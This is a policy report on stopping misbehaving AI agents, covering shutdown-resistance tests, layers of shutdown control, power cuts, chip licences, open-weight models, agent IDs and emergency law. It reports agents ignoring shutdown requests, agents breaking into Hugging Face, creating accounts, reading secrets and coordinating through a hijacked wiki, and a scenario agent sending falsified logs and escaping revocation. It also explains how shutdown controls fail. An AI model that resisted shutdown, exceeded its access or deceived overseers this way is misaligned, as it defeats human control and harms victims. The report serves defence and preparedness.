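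How often agents resist shutdown in ordinary use depends partly on how often someone tries to stop them, so even a perfectly realistic test would not give that rate. Suppose staff interrupt the refund agent in one of every 1,000 tasks and it ignores 3.6% of their requests. It would then ignore 36 requests per million tasks. But a shop that needs to stop its agent cares about the 3.6%, and that figure comes from agents interrupted during normal software work. An agent that is already misbehaving, as OpenAI's agents were in July 2026, may respond differently.

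The experiments can show that a model sometimes resists shutdown and which wording makes resistance more or less likely. A stable drive to survive would persist across different tasks and instructions, including when the model has nothing left to finish. The three models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested complied fully after the maths task, which is evidence against a strong drive of this kind in those models. The result provides little evidence about newer models, or about goals that a model might acquire in training rather than from its instructions.

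Most of these tests begin when the request or notice arrives, so low rates of resistance also don't rule out earlier attempts to keep it from being sent. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that persuaded its manager never to send a request would count as fully compliant. They suggest giving agents some influence over whether and when a request comes, then checking whether they use it.

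## Where can a running AI system be stopped?

If a model might not stop when asked, people need ways to stop it that do not depend on its response. These range from ending the agent's process (the running copy of the software around the model) to cutting the electricity to a data centre.

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), arranges such measures in a six-rung ladder, from detection to cutting power from the electricity grid. Cutting power comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response. The table splits the ladder into finer levels. Its speeds are rough estimates of how long a stop takes once whoever holds the control has decided to act.

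| Level | Who holds the control | Speed | What else stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | The shop | Seconds | Unfinished tasks | Other copies keep running |
| Credentials | The shop and the services that accept them | Seconds to hours | Anything that shares the credential | The agent holds credentials nobody knows about |
| Developer's service | The model's developer | Minutes to hours | One customer's agents, or every user's | Copies run on computers the developer does not control |
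| Cloud account | The cloud company | Minutes | The customer's website and databases | The agent can use another account |
| Data centre | Its operator | Minutes to hours | Other work on the same machines | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| Network | Internet carriers, exchanges, the data centre's operator | Minutes for one link, much longer for all | Other traffic, including remote repairs | One path stays open |
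| Power supply | The utility or grid operator | Unknown, because no procedure exists | Everything that has no backup | Backup power keeps the machines running |

Feldgoise and colleagues point out that each level in the table has narrow and broad controls, so a control further down is not always blunter. A network company can block one address or thousands, and a data centre can disconnect one chip or the whole building. A developer that withdraws a model from everyone does far more damage than a data centre that turns off one rack. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that such a withdrawal could disrupt businesses around the world. If only the shop's agent is misbehaving, the developer can close the shop's account without cutting off anyone else.

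The right level also depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues give the example of a developer stopping a criminal who uses its commercial model by blocking an address or an account. An agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. The researchers advise officials to look for the least disruptive combination that will work. To do that, officials have to find the source of the incident, which can be the slowest step. In July 2026, Hugging Face could defend its own servers, but only OpenAI could stop the agents, and for a week neither company knew whose agents they were.

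The parts of an agent may run in different places. The refund agent's process might run in Ireland while the model runs in Virginia, where it answers thousands of other customers. Switching off the process in Ireland stops the agent, but switching off a server in Virginia may not, because the developer's service will usually send the agent's next request to another machine. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) makes a similar point about powerful systems that run across many computers, for which there is "no single plug to pull". So for an agent that rents its model over the internet, the options in the upper rows of the table are less disruptive and more likely to work.

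### Stopping every part of an agent

Ending one process often leaves other parts of the job running. Suppose the refund agent has started five sub-agents and divided a backlog among them. One has scheduled 20 refunds of $200 each with the payment company for midnight. Another has copied the payment credential into a notes file.

At 11 p.m. staff end the main agent's process. The sub-agents keep running because each has its own process. At midnight the payment company sends out $4,000 in refunds, because the orders are already in its queue and no longer depend on the agent. The next morning a scheduled job starts a new agent, which loads the notes file, finds the credential and continues the old agent's work.

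A complete stop therefore has to do all of the following:

- prevent new agents from starting, including through scheduled jobs and automatic restarts
- end the main agent and every agent that it started, directly or through others
- cancel or hold the orders already queued with other companies
- cancel every credential that the agents held, copied or created
- close off shared notes and message boards, so that later agents do not resume the work
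- watch for further activity, in case something was missing from the list

A shutdown can fail if staff try to stop running agents before blocking new ones from starting. Suppose 400 agents are running, each starts another every 20 minutes, and staff can stop ten a minute. The agents add 20 a minute, so their number keeps growing. If staff block new starts first, they can stop all 400 in 40 minutes.

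Whoever runs the agents cannot take some of these steps alone. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. If OpenAI had ended every process on its own computers, the messages would still have been on the wiki, where a later agent with internet access could read them. Moody writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for many months before disclosing it. A company that finds its agents on someone else's system should tell the owner at once, if only because it needs the owner to delete what the agents left there.

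### Cancelling credentials in an emergency

When an agent does harm through a known account, cancelling the credential for that account is usually the best first step. For example, cancelling an agent's credential at the payment company stops refunds from every copy of the agent, wherever it runs.

The change may not take effect immediately, though. Some services check with the issuer each time someone uses a token. Others check only that the token has a valid signature and has not expired, so they keep accepting it after the issuer cancels it. An agent that acts every two seconds could take another 300 actions with a ten-minute token. If the token lasts 30 days, the shop would have to get each service to block it separately.

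Cancelling one credential also does not cancel any others that the agent created with it. An agent with administrator access can open new accounts, as OpenAI's agents did 22 times, and these keep working after the original account is closed. Responders have to trace each new credential back to the one that created it, which requires a record that the agent cannot edit.

Staff may hesitate to cancel an agent's credential if other work depends on it. Many workloads at OpenAI shared one credential for the package service, so cancelling it would have interrupted all of them. Giving each agent its own credential in advance takes little work and removes this reason for delay.

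If nobody knows what the agent has copied, the safe course is to replace every secret it could have read. OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets. At five minutes each, replacing them by hand would take one person about 80 hours, so a company needs to automate the job and practise it. Before starting, the company also has to shut the agent out of the place where it stores secrets, or the agent can read the new ones.

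### When a power cut would be wanted

Colgan and colleagues examined whether US authorities could stop an AI system that nobody controls by cutting its electricity, which is a popular proposal. They concluded that if officials decided to do this tomorrow, "neither federal nor state officials could swiftly do so within the law".

Their study covers US facilities that run finished models. Running a model takes far less computing power than training one, so these sites are more numerous, smaller and harder to spot than training sites.

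A power cut is the wrong response to most incidents. If a person is misusing a system, or the system has an ordinary fault, officials can order its owner to act. In an emergency that threatened civilization, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles to cutting the power. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want a power cut between these extremes, when a moderately dangerous system is running on hardware they can identify and nobody is stopping it by gentler means.

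They describe four ways to reach that point. The developer may be unwilling to act, for commercial or legal reasons. It may be unable to act because the system is operating on its own. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it. Finally, people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. This last possibility is a weakness today, as RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response.

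Colgan and colleagues argue that a hostile system would try to cause all four failures at once by deceiving or coercing the people in charge, which is a good reason not to treat the failures as independent. But this argument is hard to reconcile with the idea of a moderately dangerous system, because an agent that could deceive its developer, falsify its monitoring and intimidate officials could probably also arrange to run somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues accept that a power cut is unlikely to work on an agent that can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

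For illustration, suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the data centre has a connection of ten gigabits per second. Copying them takes

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^10 bits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. An agent that rents its model over the internet has much less to move, perhaps only its notes and some software. Finding enough computing power to run a stolen model would take longer than copying it, and a power cut is most useful during that time. RAND likewise warns that containment may not work once a system has gained significant resources before anyone detects it.

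### A fine-tuned agent on leased hardware

Colgan and colleagues illustrate the middle case with a mid-sized firm that sells cyber operations. The firm licenses a leading developer's closed model for private use, fine-tunes it (trains it further for its own purposes) and builds an agent with it. The agent runs on leased capacity in a colocation data centre, a building that houses equipment for many customers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees.

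Detection, the first step, fails because the agent sends the firm falsified logs. Records that the agent could not write to, such as the data centre's own traffic figures or the firm's bank statements, might have exposed the falsification.

Revoking credentials, the second rung, fails because the agent has used the firm's verified billing relationship to create more, and nobody has a complete list. Partial revocation would still help, and each hospital can close the accounts on its own systems without waiting for the firm.

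The developer then cannot shut down the model. Its licence restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the fine-tuned agent or the machines running it. Closed weights are usually easier to control than open ones, which anyone can copy and run, but the developer loses most of that advantage under this licence.

At the fourth rung, the data centre's operator could switch off the leased machines. If the firm believes the victims, it can ask the operator to do so, and the incident probably ends there. Shutdown is harder if the firm's logs show nothing wrong and it insists that its product is working. The operator would then have to break a contract with a paying customer because of outsiders' claims, and it might well wait for a court order. Colgan and colleagues see the courts as the realistic route to a shutdown when private firms will not act, but the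 agent would keep breaking into hospitals while lawyers prepared the case.

Officials could instead try to compel network companies to disconnect the agent. They would have to reach every carrier, exchange and operator connecting the building to the internet, using legal powers that Colgan and colleagues describe as ill-suited, untested or both. If they missed one connection, the agent could carry on. Shutting down the whole internet would avoid having to find every connection, but Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, concludes that this would do severe damage and probably still not be fully effective.

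The remaining option is to cut the building's power at the grid, which would also affect its other customers. Much of the delay in this scenario comes from contracts that the parties could have written differently. The developer's licence could have required a shutdown control, and the lease could have let the operator suspend a customer's machines on credible evidence of an attack. Either term would probably have allowed a faster response than any action by the utility.

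### Why the computers would keep running

Colgan and colleagues identify five failure modes that could currently undermine an order to cut the power, including the difficulty of physically locating the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties.

A running AI system is hard to locate because an internet address may lead only to a cloud company, which can move a customer's work between buildings. Colgan and colleagues can treat the hardware in the scenario as identifiable because the firm leases space at a known site. An agent with several stolen cloud accounts would be harder to find.

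Backup power is the most concrete obstacle to stopping an AI system by cutting its electricity. When the grid supply fails or becomes unstable, a data centre's batteries take over almost instantly and keep the computers running until its generators start. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running. PJM, the grid operator for a large part of the eastern United States, has recorded three such events since 2024.

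On July 10, 2024, a surge protector failed on a transmission line, and 60 data centres in Virginia dropped off the grid, according to Data Center Dynamics. Together they had been drawing about 1,500 megawatts. The data centres' own controls had switched to backup power in response to brief voltage disturbances. The utility's equipment did not disconnect any of them, according to the American Public Power Association.

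A similar event followed on February 17, 2025, and a much larger one on July 22, 2026. In *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, a presentation to PJM's operating committee, Wharton (2026) put the July transfer at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest PJM had experienced. A line fault in northern Virginia first led data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts to leave the grid. The sudden loss of demand raised the voltage, and another 1,099 megawatts of load left in response.

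These were automatic reactions to faults, and nobody was trying to turn the computers off, but the same equipment would respond to a deliberate cut. If someone cut the grid supply, the site would keep running until its fuel ran out, or longer if more was delivered. If a site had fuel for 24 hours, an agent acting every two seconds could take 43,200 more actions.

The events also suggest how cutting power to data centres might affect the rest of the grid. Power Magazine reported that the grid's frequency changed measurably in July 2026 but that PJM saw no effect on the reliability of the wider system. A grid that can lose more than 3,000 megawatts without warning can probably cope with the planned disconnection of one building. It might not cope with the disconnection of every data centre where an agent might be running. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which oversees the reliability of the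 North American grid, warns operators about the risk of losing many large data centres at once.

Cutting off grid power may become less useful as data centres acquire their own power plants, because the utility may have little to disconnect if a plant is on the data centre's own site. In an article on "bring your own generation", Heatmap News reports on bipartisan bills in Congress that would require large technology companies to pay for the plants and grid upgrades they need. Several states are working on similar laws, which aim to protect other customers from rising electricity bills.

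Data centre staff are better placed than the electricity company to cut power to an AI system. Many data centres have an emergency power-off control, intended for fires, that cuts both the grid and backup supplies to a room. Operators are wary of these controls because pressing one by accident causes an outage. Even so, a tested procedure for using them on part of a building would probably stop an agent sooner than calling the electricity company.

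### Why officials could not cut the power quickly

The main obstacle to cutting an AI system's power is legal. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the rules for the US grid do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computer system in one building endangering people thousands of miles away. Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the agent could have copied itself elsewhere by then.

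Responsibility for the grid is also divided. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University notes the argument that states have always regulated grid connections for retail customers, including very large ones. Federal officials are more likely to learn of an escaped agent, through the intelligence services or a developer, but a state may have authority over the data centre's connection. Even if everyone agreed that the agent was dangerous, it would take time to establish who may order a disconnection.

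The federal government has an emergency power over electricity under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It has mostly used this power to keep electricity flowing. In May 2025, for example, the Department of Energy ordered a Michigan utility to keep open a power plant it had planned to retire, according to *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the *Michigan Law Review*.

More recently the department has applied this power to data centres. Spotlight PA (2026) reported that the department now allows grid operators to direct large users to switch to their own generators during heat waves. PJM (2026) told its members that it had requested an order on January 26 directing some customers to run their backup generation if necessary to avoid a severe shortage. Such an order takes a data centre off the grid to free up electricity for others. The computers keep running on the generators,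 so to stop an agent, officials would need an order that covered the generators too.

Colgan and colleagues also criticize current policy proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. Other policies would make it harder to cut power quickly. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for spare capacity that would keep computing available through attacks and grid failures. There is good reason to want this, as Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe AI in *Load-Bearing* as rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure. But a generator that keeps a hospital's AI system running will also power an agent in the same data center that someone is trying to stop.

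Colgan and colleagues describe cutting the grid supply as "at best a weak backstop", and the evidence from Virginia supports this view. It would be more useful to prepare controls that can turn off selected machines and their backup supply while the rest of the building keeps working.

### Controls built into chips

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into a chip that limits or reports how the chip is used. It could help when the operator of a data centre refuses to act, because the control is in the chip itself. The main proposals are location checks, remote disabling and licences that expire.

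A location check works because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that never leaves the chip and sends back the result. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make the chip seem further away than it is, but the owner can't make it seem closer without extracting the key or putting another device with the same key near the server.

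Checking a chip's location would help officials find smuggled chips. It would be less useful for finding an agent, because it shows where a chip is but not what the chip is running.

With remote disabling, an authorized party sends a chip a signed command to slow down or stop. This could take effect within seconds, but someone who controls the data centre's network could block the command, or disconnect the chips from the internet and keep using them.

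A chip can be designed to run only with a licence that expires. Its built-in software checks for a signed licence that is valid for a set time or number of operations, and slows or stops the chip if no new licence arrives. An owner who blocks messages to the chip therefore causes it to slow down or stop, as long as the owner cannot tamper with its clock or counter.

Take a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second under a seven-day licence. Seven days contain 604,800 seconds, so before it needs renewal the chip can perform about

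10^15 × 604,800 ≈ 6 × 10^20 operations

A model that uses 100 billion parameters to produce each token (a piece of text about the length of a short word) needs roughly 2 × 10^11 operations per token. The licence therefore covers up to three billion tokens. Real systems run well below a chip's top speed, but even at a tenth of that speed, the licence would cover 300 million tokens. That is enough for 300,000 actions if an agent needs 1,000 tokens for each one.

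A seven-day licence expires far too slowly to interrupt an attack. If officials refuse renewal at a random point in the week, the chip has three and a half days left on average. Licences of this length are better suited to controlling training. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 165,000 of these chips for a full week at top speed. A run that lasted three months would need about 13 licences in a row, which would give officials many chances to refuse one.

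A one-hour licence would cut the remaining use to at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations, but every chip would depend on hourly contact with the licensing service. An hour's outage could stop the chips that hospitals and banks use as well as those running the agent. With a seven-day licence, chips that renew early can keep running through an outage of several days. No licence length is both short enough for emergencies and long enough to tolerate ordinary faults, which is a good reason to use licences alongside faster controls.

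By December 2025 the chip maker Nvidia had developed optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in. Many modern chips can already verify signed software and store secret keys, the basic functions a licensing system needs. But compulsory licensing of AI chips is still a proposal, and if it were adopted, older chips without the necessary protections would stay in use for years.

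US legislation on chips has focused on location. The Chip Security Act, as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have location verification before companies export them. Exporters would also have to tell the Department of Commerce if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with. The bill targets smuggling, so its main requirement would not cover a chip that stayed in the United States, like those in the Brown scenario. The AI Kill Switch Act is more relevant to escaped agents, but McEachran describes it as giving the developer the duty to throttle, suspend or shut down a system.

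Nvidia strongly objects to putting kill switches in chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that they would be a gift to hackers. The worry is well founded, because whoever stole the key that signs the commands, possibly a capable AI agent, could turn off computers in many countries at once. Requiring several independent organisations to sign each command would make theft harder, but it would also slow down an emergency stop.

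Location checks threaten privacy less than more ambitious schemes do. A check that establishes only which country a chip is in reveals little about a business. A mechanism that could tell an escaped agent from ordinary work would need to report something like what the chip was computing, which could expose medical records or trade secrets.

The objection about misuse is harder to answer with engineering. A government that could disable chips abroad to stop a dangerous agent could also use that power in a trade dispute. Foreign buyers have reason to worry about this. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. If buyers turn to chips without such controls, the controls will cover fewer of the machines that might run an agent.

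## What can be done about agents that no developer controls?

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The shutdown worked because every request to those models went through computers that Anthropic controlled.

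If the shop with the refund agent downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machine, no requests reach the developer. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model, and the loss is permanent because anyone may have a copy.

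Stolen weights create the same problem once the thief has moved them, and a model might even steal its own. In tests by Palisade Research, models broke into vulnerable computers, copied themselves there and used the copies to continue the attack, according to Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026). However, outside experts told Live Science that they worried more about criminals using agents to automate known techniques.

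### How capable the models are, and what they run on

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, the lag was 93 days for the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for the best American open model, Amazon Ergo.

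The lag is longer for hacking, which matters more here. Epoch AI, a research group, put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had measured four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Public tests may also understate the lag, perhaps because developers can train open models on similar questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones.

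If open models stay six or seven months behind closed ones, anyone will be able to download a model that hacks as well as today's best public closed models by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. But even an agent weaker than the best closed model can do harm if it can get past the defences of its target, such as a hospital.

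The largest models need serious hardware, though not a large data centre. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Shen (2026) in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up

2.8 × 10^12 × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

A server with eight 200-gigabyte chips has 1.6 terabytes of memory and could just hold the model. Serving the public takes far more hardware. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, stopped accepting subscribers three days after unveiling it because demand had overwhelmed the company's computers. Smaller models run on a laptop or a gaming PC, and Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer chips match the leading models from a year or less before.

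Someone without a server can rent one or pay for a model by use. At advertised prices, one long attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with the open model GLM-5.2, which got just as far. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 but did worse. Price will therefore stop very few people from running such an agent.

### Whether to restrict release

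As written, the AI Kill Switch Act leaves out open-weight models. Representative Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors, explained in an interview that with open weights "you can't really work with the companies to fix their models", because people download them and change whatever they want (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). He did not rule out making such models part of an "alert system" later.

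Developers cannot shut down copies of openly released models that other people run, which is a good reason not to require a shutdown switch for them. The same limit applies to stolen copies of closed models, so a company could comply fully with the bill and still be unable to stop a stolen copy. But a law can make a difference before release, while the developer still has the only copy.

The main argument for restricting the release of model weights is that nobody can reverse it. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused few of AISI's requests, and AISI got past those refusals by asking again. Anyone with a model's weights can often train refusals away. The US government's CAISI, which also tests models, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks.

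Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that a ban would also be easier to enforce than its critics suggest, because most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud service, and US law can reach both. A ban would probably deter ordinary businesses, but a determined criminal would need only one copy from another source.

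Opponents of restrictions include many of the largest technology companies. Their open letter of July 24, 2026, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. In July, closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack but an open model did, which supports the first argument. Many signatories also have a commercial interest, because they sell chips, cloud services or software that people use with open models.

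So does Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a blanket ban but wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, he also thinks a US ban on using Chinese models would miss the point because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar middle course, in which how open a model can be depends on how safe its developer has shown it to be.

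Testing before release seems the best of these options, because it leaves harmless models alone and happens while a release can still be refused. But most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*), so an American test would not govern their release. In July, Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions of its own (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

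The US government has so far moved towards promoting American open models instead. The Star reported that a bill to promote them and publicise the risks of Chinese open models advanced in Congress in September. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, by mid-October, the government had not blacklisted any Chinese open-model company over claims that the company had copied American models. Even a strict rule would leave already published models in circulation.

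### Checking who rents the computers

An agent needs more than its weights to keep going by itself. AISI's RepliBench, a set of tests for autonomous replication, also covers deploying a copy on new computers and obtaining money or computing power. Other companies have a chance to intervene when an agent seeks these resources.

| Measure | Who has to adopt it | What happens to an unregistered agent |
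|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Cloud companies, ideally in every country | It cannot rent computers until a person or company passes the check |
| Agent identifiers | Whoever runs the agent, and the services it uses | It gets slower or narrower access |
| Refusal of service | Banks, hosts and platforms | It cannot open an account or loses the one it has |
| Stronger defences | Anyone with a system worth attacking | Defenders treat it like any other intruder |

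Banks in many countries must verify who their customers are, a duty known as "know your customer". In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a similar rule for US cloud companies, but it never took effect. The rule would have required them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large AI models, and it would have let the department bar customers engaged in malicious hacking, according to Mayer Brown (2024) and Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Proposes "Know Your Customer" Requirements* (2024).

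It would have done little about an escaped agent anyway. The reporting duty covered training, but an agent needs only enough hardware to run a finished model. That may be a single server, which looks like an ordinary small order. The checks applied only to foreigners, and an agent could avoid them by taking over a verified customer's account, as in the Brown University scenario.

Identity checks are more useful after something has gone wrong. A cloud company that has a customer's name can call them, and investigators can find out who else that customer has paid. The checks also allow narrower responses. If Anthropic had known its customers' nationalities in June, it might have kept the two models running for Americans. The objections are about privacy and power, because the checks would show the US government who uses American cloud services around the world. According to Lawfare, allies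 as well as adversaries were likely to be concerned.

### Giving agents an identity

A cloud company knows which customer is renting a server but not which of that customer's agents is sending malformed orders to a courier. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one session with its own user and history. The ID combines a unique identifier with information such as who runs the system, its past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created it or that it created.

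Suppose the refund agent presents its ID to the payment company and the courier, then malfunctions at both. Each company can block that ID and report it to whoever runs the agent. Two reports about the same ID make the fault easier to recognise, and the links between IDs identify any sub-agents. An ordinary credential usually identifies the agent to only one service, so it would not connect the two reports.

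The scheme works only if nobody can fake an ID. Chan and colleagues consider three kinds of fraud: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging one in someone else's name, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Digital signatures and existing standards for proving where content comes from could help prevent all three.

An ID also needs to lead to someone who can answer for the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls this identity binding. Someone verifies the identity of a person or company and links it to the agent, much as a registry links a number plate to a driver. The name need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only for a purpose such as a lawsuit.

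For agents that people run themselves, there is no company to issue the ID. The 2024 proposal leaves the practical details open but suggests a standalone service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which automatically issues security certificates for websites. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that agents can generate cryptographically without a central provider. It also explains that a fingerprint of the weights is not enough, because the shop's agent and a criminal's would have the same fingerprint if they were built from the same release.

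A self-generated identifier can show that two requests came from the same source, but an agent with a bad record could discard it and make another. Identity binding makes this harder, because the agent would need another person or company to vouch for it.

Services also have to decide what to do with agents that have no ID. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend letting them in but limiting how fast they can act, since many people will have good reasons to run their own agents. Suppose a payment company limits unregistered agents to $50 a day per account. An agent with 1,000 accounts could still move $50,000 a day. The limit therefore works only if accounts are hard to open in bulk, which again means checking who is behind them.

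The service must also recognize that a visitor is an agent, and tests for telling software from people are unreliable. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest separate "agent channels" that attract agents by being faster and simpler than pages made for people. If a harmful program began spreading among agents, a service could close that channel without cutting off human customers. But an agent that can use the human pages may do so instead.

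The main limit of agent IDs is that an agent breaking into a server has no reason to present one. Hugging Face would have known at once whose agents had broken in if the agents had presented IDs. IDs are good for stopping agents that malfunction in the open, but they help with hidden agents only where a service treats a missing ID as a reason for caution.

They also carry risks for ordinary users. If someone steals an ID, investigators may accuse the wrong person, and records of an agent's activity may reveal a lot about its user. Less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers. Chan, Kolt and colleagues therefore recommend limited experiments, starting where agents make large payments or contact people.

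Adoption has barely begun. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* said it was too early to know whether such systems would work at scale. According to *AI Identity* (2026), as of April 2026 the United States had no federal law on AI identity, and no technical standard covered the whole chain from a person to an agent to the agents it delegates to.

### Refusing service and strengthening defences

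The services an agent depends on can deny it what it needs only if all of them refuse, but those it might harm can protect themselves by refusing on their own. If 95 of 100 hosts turn away an agent looking for a server, it loses some time and moves to one of the other five. A bank that refuses to let an unverified agent move money protects its own customers whatever other banks do.

Banks and payment companies are the best place to start, partly because many already check identities. Criminals can still lend an agent their accounts, and cryptocurrency lets it hold money without a bank. A bank could reduce the damage by delaying large payments from unregistered agents for a day, to allow time to cancel them. Chan, Wei and colleagues note that tools for undoing an agent's actions are useful even if few companies adopt them, whereas IDs need to be widely recognized.

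Stronger defences work even when nobody knows what the agent is or who runs it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, the only useful preparation is to invest in resilience now, so that the agent has less to attack. Useful steps include closing unused accounts, installing fixes, keeping backups that an intruder can't reach, and having a way to run a hospital ward or a shop till without the network.

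Open models lag behind the best closed models, and AISI treats this lag as time for defenders to use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses first. That time is short, and attackers can use a published fix to work out how to attack users who don't have it yet. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers therefore need to get fixes to users almost as soon as they publish them.

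Open models also help defenders, and Hugging Face's chief executive argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The critic seems right about hospitals, many of which cannot take their equipment offline to install every new fix. Cheap tools won't help them unless someone also pays for the staff and spare equipment.

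### Preparing for an emergency

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, warns that damaging AI incidents may become persistent. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues at RAND recommended how governments and developers should prepare for the most serious kind, a loss of control. Some of the measures they recommended now exist, though often they were introduced for other reasons.

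To improve detection, they wanted governments and developers to agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for recognising it, but official definitions still differ. They also asked for better standardised tests, and AISI and CAISI have made progress on this by publishing assessments of leading open-weight models. They wanted governments to track computing resources too, but the US cloud rule that would have supplied some of the information never took effect.

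Somani and colleagues recommended that developers write clear escalation protocols and practise them. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts is one such protocol, but the company adopted it only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Somani and colleagues also asked governments to consider compulsory incident reporting and to protect employees who raise concerns. California enacted rules on both for large developers in September 2025.

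Somani and colleagues advised preparing fast, flexible containment measures and funding research into better ones. OpenAI's planned tool for halting evaluations across the company and Anthropic's automatic blocking of flagged actions partly follow this advice, but both work only on the companies' own systems. Somani and colleagues also urged governments to help protect model weights from theft. This may be their most valuable recommendation for closed models, because every measure available after a theft is weaker.

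States could begin to cooperate without a new treaty. Chatham House suggests extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, to shocks caused by AI, and having a United Nations office write protocols for incidents that cross borders. Both are still proposals, but China had already added AI security incidents to its national emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Chinese officials can use that plan as a domestic framework, but a hospital in another country would not learn from it whom to call.

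Many of RAND's recommendations depend on a developer that can detect and contain the problem. Governments should therefore also rehearse an incident with no such developer, in which dozens of hospitals report the same intruder, the model is free to download and nobody knows who is running it. Officials would have to find out which cloud companies and banks can be reached at night, what evidence each needs before it suspends a customer, and who may share one hospital's records with the others.

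## What does the law require, and who can order a shutdown?

As of December 2026, whom officials can legally order to shut down an AI agent depends heavily on the country. No US federal law requires AI developers to maintain a kill switch or gives officials a general power to order a shutdown. The European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but that would not stop a copy running elsewhere.

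| Law | Status | What it does about shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | In force | Let the Commerce Department restrict foreigners' access to a model |
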